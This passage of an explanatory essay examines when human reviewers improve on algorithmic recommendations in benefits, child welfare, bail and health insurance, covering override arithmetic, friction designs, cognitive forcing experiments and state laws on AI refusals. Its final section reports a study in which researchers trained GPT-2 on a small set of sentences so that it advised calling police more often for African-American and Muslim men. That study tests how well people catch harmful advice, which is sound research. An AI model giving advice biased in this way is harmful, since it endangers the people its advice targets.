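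Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the AI was least sure about by showing them its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People would probably have even fewer errors to find with a stronger model.

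### What the reviewer knows that the tool does not

Reviewers often have facts that the tool lacks, so these results are not discouraging for every kind of human review. The break-even condition shows which of those facts are worth acting on. In the benefits office, c has to be more than nine times f, so a caseworker who overrides flags because of some fact about the claimant can meet the condition only if that fact is more than nine times as common among wrong flags as among right ones.

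Suppose one caseworker overrides a flag whenever the file contains a letter from an employer correcting the claimant's income. Another does it whenever the claimant sounds honest on the phone. With invented but plausible numbers, a month's work might look like this:

| Reason for overriding | Wrong flags overridden (of 100) | Right flags overridden (of 900) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
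| None: every flag upheld | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Employer's letter | 45 | 9 | 936 |
| Claimant sounds honest | 60 | 360 | 600 |

The caseworker who trusts the claimants' voices catches more errors than the one who looks for letters, so an office that measured only the catch rate would consider the first a better reviewer. Both have information that the tool lacks, but only the letters distinguish wrong flags from right ones.

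*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, describes call screeners in Allegheny County who had useful information when a technical fault fed wrong data into the county's child welfare tool. For example, some database queries returned zeros instead of records, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off, and the screeners did not know about the fault.

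Screeners often acted as though they knew when a displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15 out of 20, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and to about 30 percent of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

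Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a case the tool rated most serious without investigating. Staff closed 43 percent of the cases that the fault had wrongly put in this group without investigating, compared with 34 percent of the whole group. The difference is small and hard to convert into a catch rate and a false override rate, because a high score only estimates risk, and what the caller reported could be a good reason not to investigate even when the score was correct.

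De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners succeeded mainly because they could still hear the call and open the original records, which contained the history the tool had lost. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who had only worked with a score might not do as well. The study compares the displayed scores with what the same tool would have produced from correct data, so it is better evidence that people notice faulty inputs than that they notice when a properly working model scores a family wrongly.

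*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records for some of the referrals. With the score, they arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial shows that the score improved the supervisors' decisions, but not that their decisions were better than the score alone, which is the comparison in the break-even condition.

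Grimon and Mills tried to answer that second question for the 4,681 referrals in their trial. The law did not allow the county to rely on the tool alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the workers chose. They knew the outcomes wherever this rule would have led to the same decision the workers made. For the other cases they had to make assumptions. One, which favoured the tool, was that children whom the workers investigated but who scored below the top 30 percent would have been no worse off without an investigation.

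Workers who could see the score did slightly better than even this generous version of the tool at preventing harm to children, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. So the trial is good evidence that the workers did not make decisions less accurate than the tool's, and weaker evidence that they made them more accurate.

The workers seem to have used their discretion well with the children whom the tool rated most at risk. When workers could not see the score, the top-rated children they did not investigate later suffered far more harm than average. When workers could see it, they investigated no more of the top-rated children, but those they did not investigate came to little more harm than the average child. The score's benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. In those cases the team could weigh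 what the caller had just reported against the family history behind the score.

The bail judges show that extra information does not guarantee good overrides. Their reports listed facts that the tool did not use, including the full charges, whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns of the officer who prepared the case. The 10 percent who beat the tool appear to have picked out the facts that mattered. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

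The length of the delay that friction adds therefore matters less than what the reviewer can do during it. A reviewer who can make a phone call or open a file might learn a fact that separates wrong flags from right ones.

### Ben Green's objection to required oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, is less worried about whether reviewers make better decisions than about how requiring human review affects the agencies that buy the tools. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the overseeing. Much of the evidence suggests they can't. In a 2025 Financial Times article listed in the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green pointed out that overseers must get through many cases on a tight schedule.

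If that is right, the requirement can be worse than useless. If critics find serious faults in a model that flags benefit fraud, the agency can answer that a caseworker always makes the final decision, and keep using the model. When an innocent claimant later loses their income, the agency and the company that sold the model can both blame the caseworker, who had the power to override the flag. But the caseworker had only a few minutes and no way to examine the model. The people who could have fixed the model, or decided not to buy it, face less pressure to do either.

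By this reasoning, friction could make the problem worse. A compulsory text box makes a review look more serious than a single click does, and it leaves a written record in the caseworker's name. If the box doesn't help the caseworker find errors, it gives the agency a better defence without benefiting the claimant.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Agencies could still use human reviewers, but could no longer cite their mere presence as a safeguard.

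Some evidence contradicts the part of the argument about blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a release that goes badly if a tool advised it. On this account, the tool protects officials from blame, whereas Green expects officials to take the blame for the tool. Both could happen in different places. A judge has more standing than a junior caseworker, and can more easily defend a decision by saying that the software recommended it.

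The strongest reply is that reviewers can help when a tool fails unexpectedly. An agency can test a tool thoroughly and still have its database send the wrong records for a week, much as Allegheny County's did. Suppose a fault raised the error rate in the benefits office from 10 to 60 percent. Caseworkers would then improve accuracy as long as their catch rate was more than two-thirds of their false override rate, a condition that even random overrides would meet. Reviewers who slightly lower accuracy in ordinary weeks could therefore be worth keeping as insurance against the bad ones, provided they still look at the files and can report when the flags stop making sense.

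The strength of Green's objection depends on what agencies would do if the law did not require human review. If the public accepts a faulty tool only because of the requirement, dropping it might stop an agency from buying the tool. If the agency would buy the tool anyway to save money, dropping the requirement would leave claimants with the same faulty flags and no caseworker to question them. Green's demand for evidence makes sense in either case. An office could begin to meet it by giving caseworkers closed cases with known outcomes and the tool's original flags, then counting how many wrong flags and how many right ones they override.

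## The case for adding friction only to some decisions

So far, both sides have mostly treated friction as something an office adds to every decision or to none. The middle view is that an office should add it only where it is likely to do more good than harm. A caseworker who gets 1,000 flags a month can't study them all closely but might manage 50, and it is hard to choose which 50. An office could choose based on the stakes, the reviewer's skill, how people behaved in past cases, the tool's confidence level, or whether the decision would hurt the person affected.

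### Weighing the stakes against the cost

The break-even condition weights all errors equally. A fuller rule weights each kind of error by the harm it does. Under this rule, an office should add a step when the harm prevented by catching more errors exceeds the harm from extra false overrides plus the value of the time the step takes.

As before, e is the tool's error rate. Call the rise in the catch rate Δc and the rise in the false override rate Δf. M is the harm of missing one wrong recommendation, V is the harm of overriding one right recommendation, and T is the cost of the added time per decision. The step is worth adding if

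e × Δc × M > (1 − e) × Δf × V + T

In this example, the benefits office has two groups, each with 1,000 flagged claims. All the numbers are invented. In both groups, 10 percent of the tool's flags are wrong. The proposed step is a 15-minute check of the file, which costs $10 in caseworkers' time. It raises the catch rate from 30 to 40 percent and the false override rate from 5 to 7 percent. In each group, caseworkers therefore catch 10 more wrong flags but override 18 more right ones, a net increase of eight mistakes.

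In the first group, upholding a flag means a small monthly deduction, which the claimant can recover on appeal. A wrong deduction causes $150 worth of hardship and effort, and failing to make a justified one costs the office $300. In the second group, upholding a flag ends the rent support that keeps someone housed. Wrongly ending it does $20,000 worth of harm, and wrongly continuing it costs $3,000.

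| Per 1,000 flags | Small deduction | Loss of housing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by 10 extra catches | $1,500 | $200,000 |
| Harm of 18 extra false overrides | $5,400 | $54,000 |
| Caseworkers' time | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Net benefit of the check | −$13,900 | $136,000 |

For the deductions, the caseworkers' time alone costs more than the check could save. For housing, the check is worthwhile even though it makes the office's decisions less accurate, and it would remain so as long as wrongly losing a home did more than $6,400 worth of harm.

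If the tool improves, the check may no longer be worth its cost. At an error rate of 2 percent, the same check would prevent only $40,000 of harm in the housing group and would cost $68,800. The delay does claimants little harm if they keep their rent support during the check, but if the payments stop, a delay that does each claimant more than $136 worth of harm cancels the whole benefit.

The rule depends on accurate inputs, and few offices have measured how much a step changes either rate. The harms also fall on different people, since the claimant loses the home and taxpayers lose the money. An agency could avoid checks by putting a low value on a lost home, so it should have to publish its figures. People who think that anyone facing eviction is owed proper consideration will want the check even where the calculated net benefit is negative.

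### Choosing by the reviewer's skill

A reviewer who knows less than the tool gains little from hesitating before taking its advice. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore tried "selective frictions", which slowed people down only in subjects where they seemed to know more than the AI.

In one experiment, 100 Americans answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects. They answered the first 20 without help. On the other 40, they could click a button to see the AI's answer. For 47 people, one click was enough. The other 53 were in the friction group, where anyone who had beaten the AI's average score in a subject had to click a second button each time they wanted its answer in that subject. A message beside the second button compared the two scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the AI's answer.

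The AI was an early OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003. The researchers worsened its answers in foreign policy and computer science so that its accuracy would vary widely across topics.

| Subject | AI's accuracy (approximate) | People given the second button (of 53) | Accuracy, no-friction group | Accuracy, friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
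| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

The friction group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often in every subject, and the group's accuracy did not change significantly in any of them. People consulted the AI less even in biology, where nobody saw the second button and they had the most to gain from its help. Collins and colleagues suggest that warnings about the AI's weak subjects lowered people's opinion of it in general. Consistent with this, by the end the friction group gave lower estimates of the AI's accuracy in all four subjects, and higher estimates of their own. If the same thing happened in a benefits office, a warning that the tool is poor at housing cases might lead caseworkers to ignore its good advice about income.

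The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra click from that of the message. Knowing that an AI gets 3 questions in 10 right is useful, and might have changed people's behaviour without any friction. The quiz was also a crude test of skill, with five questions per subject. Someone guessing at random among four options has about a 37 percent chance of getting at least two of the five right, which was enough to count as better than an AI with 30 percent accuracy.

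A more basic problem is that this kind of friction disappears as tools get better. No participant beat the AI in biology, and current models do at least that well on school-level questions. Choosing by skill makes more sense when reviewers have information the tool lacks, as Allegheny County's call screeners did, but a quiz would not measure that advantage.

### Learning from past behaviour

Designers can also let software learn from past decisions which kind of help works for whom. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices tend to earn the highest score. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, given that person's health, goals and preferences.

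Before each question, the system observes five things. The first two are how much the participant enjoys thinking hard, according to a short questionnaire, and how well they did on three opening questions. The third is their record so far on questions of the same type. The fourth is the question's type, which is whether intensity, safety, the person's goal or a medical condition makes one plan better. The fifth is whether the AI's recommendation is correct.

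The system then chooses whether to offer no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show both, or provide a button that reveals both on request. The button is a mild form of friction.

What it tries to maximise is a reward for each question:

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

The value of p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise. Likewise, d is 1 if they later answer a question of that type correctly without help and 0 otherwise, which measures learning. The designers set λ between 0 and 1 according to how much they care about learning, and at 0 only the current answer counts.

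The system learned from 142 people who had each answered 24 questions while the kind of help varied more or less at random. The version that maximised current accuracy ignored later effects, so in effect it learned which kind of help had led to the most correct answers in each situation. With 64 possible situations and four kinds of help, there were on average only about 13 past decisions for each combination.

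The accuracy version still worked well in two new experiments. The first had 316 participants, and the AI was wrong on 6 of the 21 questions with help available. People using the accuracy version did better than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. The second had 964 participants, and the AI was wrong on 4 of 15 questions. There, the accuracy version also beat always showing only an explanation and choosing the help at random. In each experiment, one group of participants outperformed the AI. Those who enjoyed thinking hard scored 75 percent against the AI's 71 in the first, and those who enjoyed it less scored 77 against 73 in the second.

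Learning was harder to improve. The first experiment was the only one in which the version designed for learning taught people more than the version designed for accuracy, and it did so only among people who enjoyed thinking less than others did.

The accuracy results are less impressive than they look because the researchers had told the system which recommendations were wrong. It mostly showed recommendations that were right and withheld those that were wrong. There were only two exercise plans to choose from, so the system could work out the right one whenever the AI had picked the wrong one, and could have achieved 100 percent accuracy by giving people the answer. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic and say that it kept the experiment simple. The results are good evidence that people decide better without bad advice, but an office would need some way to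 identify bad advice before it could withhold it.

It would also need prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, which caseworkers often get late or never. And it would have to keep data on how much each caseworker likes to think, a practice that Buçinca and colleagues warn could lead to unfair treatment at work.

Two smaller findings apply to any office that adds friction. When help was available on request, people who enjoyed thinking hard asked for it 52 percent of the time and the others only 21 percent, so the same button can slightly inconvenience one caseworker and keep another from using the help almost entirely. In the second experiment, people who enjoyed hard thinking less learned more from explanations without recommendations than from both together, but they also followed the AI's errors more often. When the AI was wrong, its explanations were true but irrelevant, and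 thinking about a misleading fact may make it more convincing.

### Choosing by the tool's confidence

A tool's confidence is the obvious substitute for knowing when it is wrong. An office could let caseworkers handle high-confidence flags quickly and slow them down on the rest. Similarly, a clinic might reserve a second reader for high-risk scans.

Using confidence to choose which decisions to slow down depends on the tool being less confident when it is wrong, but Xu and colleagues found that it often isn't. If confidence were equally uninformative in the benefits office, closer review of the 200 least confident flags would cover about 20 of the 100 wrong ones, no more than reviewing 200 at random.

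With a better tool, the 200 might include 60 of the wrong flags. That would be an improvement, since three in ten flags would be wrong in the slow group and only one in twenty in the fast group. But 40 innocent claimants would still be in the fast group, where caseworkers had been encouraged to approve flags quickly, and theirs could be some of the worst errors. If a database merges the earnings of two people with the same name, the tool will calculate a large undeclared income for one of them and probably flag that person with great confidence, because the mistake is in the data and nothing in the calculation is uncertain.

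An office can find out how often confident flags are wrong by sending a random sample of them through the slow process as well. If caseworkers find many errors in the sample, the tool's confidence is a poor guide. High-stakes flags should also get the slower review, however confident the tool is. An office that slowed down only uncertain cases would let a caseworker end someone's rent support in seconds when the tool reported high confidence.

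### Extra steps only for refusals

It is much easier to tell whether a decision hurts the person affected than whether it is wrong. An office can therefore require extra work only for unfavourable decisions, such as refusals or dismissals, and keep favourable ones fast.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) adds friction to only some health insurance decisions. Ordinary staff may approve a request for care, but software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse or change a request on those grounds, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

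A refusal also takes more paperwork than an approval, which only has to specify the approved service. To refuse, the insurer has to explain its clinical reasons in writing and give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The law also requires the insurer to decide on care that has not yet happened, normally within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to health. These deadlines prevent the insurer from effectively refusing care by prolonging its review.

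California already had a rule about licensed reviewers. The new part, which covers AI and other software, took effect on January 1, 2025, as the lawyers Yoo and Harned explain in *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Lawyers disagree about its scope. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, write that a licensed professional must also make any determination that leads to an approval. The narrower reading, which leaves out approvals, seems right to me. One sentence in the law could support Brown and Grimm's reading if taken alone, but it refers back to a clause that covers only refusals and modifications. The California State Senate page on the bill also describes its purpose in terms of denials, delays and modifications.

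The law was still on the books in April 2026, when KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Other states have since passed their own. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes an Iowa law, in force since July, that lets AI do the first review of a request but leaves refusals to qualified reviewers. A Georgia law that divides the work in a similar way takes effect in January 2027.

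These laws differ in how much they require of the person who signs. In Nebraska, an algorithm can't be the "sole basis" for a refusal, and an insurer could argue that any signature satisfies that. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgment. According to the American Medical Association, Texas goes furthest, barring automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". California specifies what the professional must consider but sets no minimum time for doing so. A doctor who signed a batch of refusals without reading them would break the law, but a regulator who checked only the signatures might not find out.

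The state laws also don't reach everyone, because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, broadly overrides state law (Monahan, 2026, *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*). President Trump has issued an executive order against what it calls excessive state regulation of AI. National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that the order could weaken enforcement of the state laws and push states toward weaker reforms.

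California has since applied the same idea to employment. Its "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output and must notify the worker, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

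### Where the errors go

Slowing down refusals while keeping approvals quick is likely to produce more approvals, including wrong ones. For example, an insurer's software might recommend approving 800 of 1,000 requests and refusing 200, with 40 mistakes in each group. Staff who follow every recommendation would make all 80 mistakes. Suppose a clinician then has to review every recommended refusal, and approves 30 of the 40 patients the software was wrong to reject and 20 of the 160 it was right to reject. Wrongful refusals would fall from 40 to 10, and wrongful approvals would rise from 40 to 60.

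Under the cost rule, that is a good trade if the benefit of 30 patients getting care they need outweighs 20 unnecessary treatments plus the clinicians' time, as it often will. But a wrongful approval can injure a patient as well as waste the insurer's money, for example when the unnecessary treatment is an operation.

The other 40 wrongful approvals remain, because no clinician has to look at them. Friction on refusals even makes these errors harder to catch. Agreeing with a recommended refusal takes work, which discourages overreliance, but staff can agree with a recommended approval with a click and have to pass the case to a clinician to disagree.

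These numbers are invented, and insurers may not behave this way. An insurer that wanted to keep refusing could hire more clinicians and hurry them, or refuse on grounds other than medical necessity, since SB 1120's restriction on software covers only medical necessity. New rules require Maryland insurers to report how many adverse decisions they make and whether they used AI, and Washington insurers to report refusals made with its help, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Those figures could show refusals falling, but not how many of the additional approvals were mistakes. A regulator would have to audit a sample of approvals to find out.

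California has also passed a law that applies whichever way a decision goes. From January 2027, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. That suits treatment, where recommending too much or too little can injure the patient.

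In some offices, it isn't clear which outcome is harmful. Refusing a treatment or dismissing a worker plainly hurts the person affected. In child welfare, though, an investigation can distress an innocent family, while closing the case can leave a child in danger. Allegheny County's requirement for a supervisor's approval adds friction to closing a case, but someone mainly worried about unjustified investigations would add it to opening one.

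## Do pauses and deciding first reduce reliance on wrong AI advice?

Once an office has chosen which decisions to slow down, it needs a step that helps caseworkers make better decisions. The cheapest options are changes to the software's interface. The software can hold back its advice for half a minute, show it only on request, or ask for the caseworker's own answer first. All three are forms of cognitive forcing. A 2021 experiment supported trying them, but several later experiments found no benefit.

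### Judging the tool instead of the advice

People often decide that a tool is good and then follow it without checking each recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, base this idea on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast kind that uses rules of thumb and a slow kind that analyses. Analysis takes effort, so people save it for occasions that seem to need it. A caseworker whose rule of thumb is "this tool is usually right" will accept the next fraud flag because the tool raised it, even if the evidence in the file is weak.

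The theory would also explain why people often accept wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation. Designers expect readers to notice when an explanation makes no sense, but a reader who relies on a general impression may notice only that there is one, and take this as another sign that the tool is competent.

Doctors had already tried to interrupt this kind of quick thinking with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and the habit of ruling out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the approach to AI advice in three ways.

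During a forced wait, people see only the case, so they may form a guess and then check whether the advice fits it. With advice on request, people see the advice only if they click a button. Because they asked for it, they may read it more carefully and be less inclined to resist it, as people sometimes resist unsolicited advice. With a decide-first design, people answer before they see the advice, so it can't shape their first answer. That should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a suggested answer. If the tool then disagrees with them, they may want to know why.

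All three designs depend on the person being able to form a worthwhile opinion without the tool.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the designs on 199 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a substitute that tasted similar but had fewer. They made each choice from a list of about ten ingredients.

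A simulated AI gave advice that identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the starchy ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. Anyone who looked carefully at the photograph had a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

Some participants worked without the AI. Some saw its advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note about how confident the AI was. Others used one of the three forcing designs, the first of which included a 30-second wait. Each person tried two of these set-ups.

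| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient found, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The second row shows that about half the people working alone found the right ingredient on these questions, but hardly anyone did after seeing wrong advice with a plain explanation. Forcing reversed slightly less than half of this drop in accuracy.

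Overall accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point with the forcing designs, and that could be chance. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so an improvement of 19 points on those should have raised the total by almost 5 points. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for people who had plain explanations. Sceptics of friction predict this trade-off, and by the cost rule it is worthwhile only where missing an error does more harm than overriding a correct recommendation.

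The rate at which people caught the AI's wrong ingredient rose from 36 to 52 percent. But in both groups, about a quarter of people rejected that ingredient and then picked another wrong one. That second mistake can't happen in a yes-or-no decision, so forcing could help somewhat more there.

The experiment doesn't show which of the three designs is best. They did not differ significantly, but few people saw each one. The experiment also excluded 49 recruits who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Excluding them makes sense in a laboratory, but a design used in an office has to work for careless reviewers too.

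Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations, though no more difficult. Average trust and liking were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. But the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A designer who chose the interface users said they preferred might therefore pick the one that led them to accept the most wrong advice.

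### Need for cognition

Forcing might also work better for some people than others. Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent in the higher half. In the lower half, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that forcing might widen the gap between people who already do well at such tasks and people who don't.

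The evidence that forcing helps people who enjoy thinking more than it helps others is weak. Both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent in the half who enjoyed thinking more and from 9 to 26 percent in the other half. The gap appears only in the harder, two-part task, which almost everyone failed. With plain explanations, the half who enjoyed thinking more also followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient more often, 77 percent of the time compared with 50 percent. Forcing may have helped them more partly because they relied too much on the AI more often to begin with.

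People in the higher half, who enjoy thinking more, trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations, even though they seemed to benefit more from them. The lower half showed no such dislike, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit people who enjoy thinking less. Giving advice only on request seems a poor choice for that group. In the later exercise-plan experiments, such people asked for help only about a fifth of the time, so they made most of their decisions without it.

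### What a short delay does

The forced wait drew on an earlier paper, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it was slow. Most software designers try to make programs respond quickly, but Park and colleagues questioned whether that was the right aim when an algorithm helps with something as serious as a parole decision.

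A delay might help by giving people time to move away from the tool's answer. Rastogi and colleagues developed this account in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020). They see anchoring as partly a rational compromise, because reconsidering a suggested answer takes time and someone in a hurry stops adjusting too early. They ran two online experiments, one on how different amounts of time affected anchoring and one on a strategy for allocating time.

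Extra time can also make people more likely to follow the tool's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, reports that the effect of time pressure in earlier studies depended on whether people saw the recommendation before deciding. When they saw it first, those in a hurry were less likely to depart from it. When they decided first, those in a hurry tended to keep their own answer, while those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's. A pause seems to make people more willing to give up whichever answer came first. If an office had caseworkers decide first and then pause for a long time after seeing the advice, they might accept more of it, including advice that is wrong.

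Friction also takes time, and in some settings delay is dangerous. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, looked for AI help that would make people in places like emergency rooms both more accurate and faster. Research reviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* suggests that showing the advice before the person decides may give a better balance of accuracy and time for hurried decisions. If so, the design that best protects a caseworker with an hour could be wrong for a nurse with two minutes.

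Newer experiments with chatbots point to another problem, which is that people draw conclusions about the software from how long it takes to reply. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its replies started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how people used the system, such as how often they sent new requests. But people who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

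A wait meant to make people more critical of the AI could therefore make them more impressed by it. The screen in the meal experiment invited this interpretation by telling people during the wait that the AI was processing the image. But *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020) found that slow responses lowered trust in algorithms, because people thought prediction should be easy for a machine. Neither study tested whether people caught more errors. A designer could avoid some of the confusion by showing the case file during the pause and telling reviewers that the time is for reading it.

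O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a forcing method that makes doctors answer questions instead of watching a countdown. The method is a checklist called SLOW, which asks doctors whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Volunteers from the medical profession worked without AI on ten written cases, each designed to encourage a particular thinking error. Half had to complete the checklist after each case.

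Those with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, and those without it got 3.1. This difference could be chance, and the checklist's true effect could plausibly be anything from almost one fewer correct case to about half a case more. The checklist group took about 25 minutes and the others about 23, which could also be chance. The researchers suspected that some people had just clicked through the questions. About three-quarters of the people who started did not give usable answers, so the trial was much smaller than planned and could have missed a modest benefit. Doctors who tried the checklist in separate interviews thought it had made them more thoughtful.

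These delays last seconds or minutes. A wait of several days is a different intervention because it gives new information time to arrive and people time to calm down.

### Deciding first while the tool fails

In theory, the benefit is clearest for the decide-first design, because a reviewer who has already reached a correct answer should notice when a faulty tool contradicts it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors.

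Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from what they believed was a working AI system. The researchers told them it had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

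Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so each group's accuracy there is also its catch rate. The decide-first group scored 52 percent, and the group that saw the advice first scored 65 percent.

The study gives good reason to doubt that deciding first protects reviewers from a failing tool, but it is only weak evidence that deciding first makes them more vulnerable. Each group had only 24 people, their scores varied widely, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, the gap between the groups in the last block could be due to chance.

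The participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start, so they had not become worse at hearing heart murmurs. But once the AI's reliability fell, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 percent figure led people to question their own judgment instead of the system.

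This was sensible, given what they had heard about the AI. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 75 of every 100 recordings, the AI is right about 96, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 27 recordings. The AI will be right on 24 (96 percent of the doctor's 25 mistakes) and the doctor on 3 (4 percent of the doctor's 75 correct answers). A doctor who believes the 96 percent figure should therefore side with the AI in eight of every nine disagreements. Deciding first makes a disagreement obvious but gives the doctor no new evidence about who is wrong.

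Few participants noticed the long run of disagreements, which should eventually have made them suspicious. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. Participants had no patient to examine and little other medical information, which would have made errors harder to spot. On the other hand, they worked in a quiet room without other duties, and real malfunctions are often subtler than a fall to zero. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as another sign of malfunction, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the mismatch. Accounting for experience did not change the findings, but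 11 experienced doctors are too few to show much about experts.

Deciding first may still have a use that this experiment could not measure, which is to keep doctors in practice.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

Errors are especially hard to catch when each one looks reasonable. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they decided whether to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

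Without AI advice, neither group was significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. Other participants saw advice from a language model, GPT-2. For some, the researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The model's advice came in two styles. In one, it recommended that participants request either police or medical help. In the other, it flagged only the calls in which it detected a risk of violence, without recommending a response.

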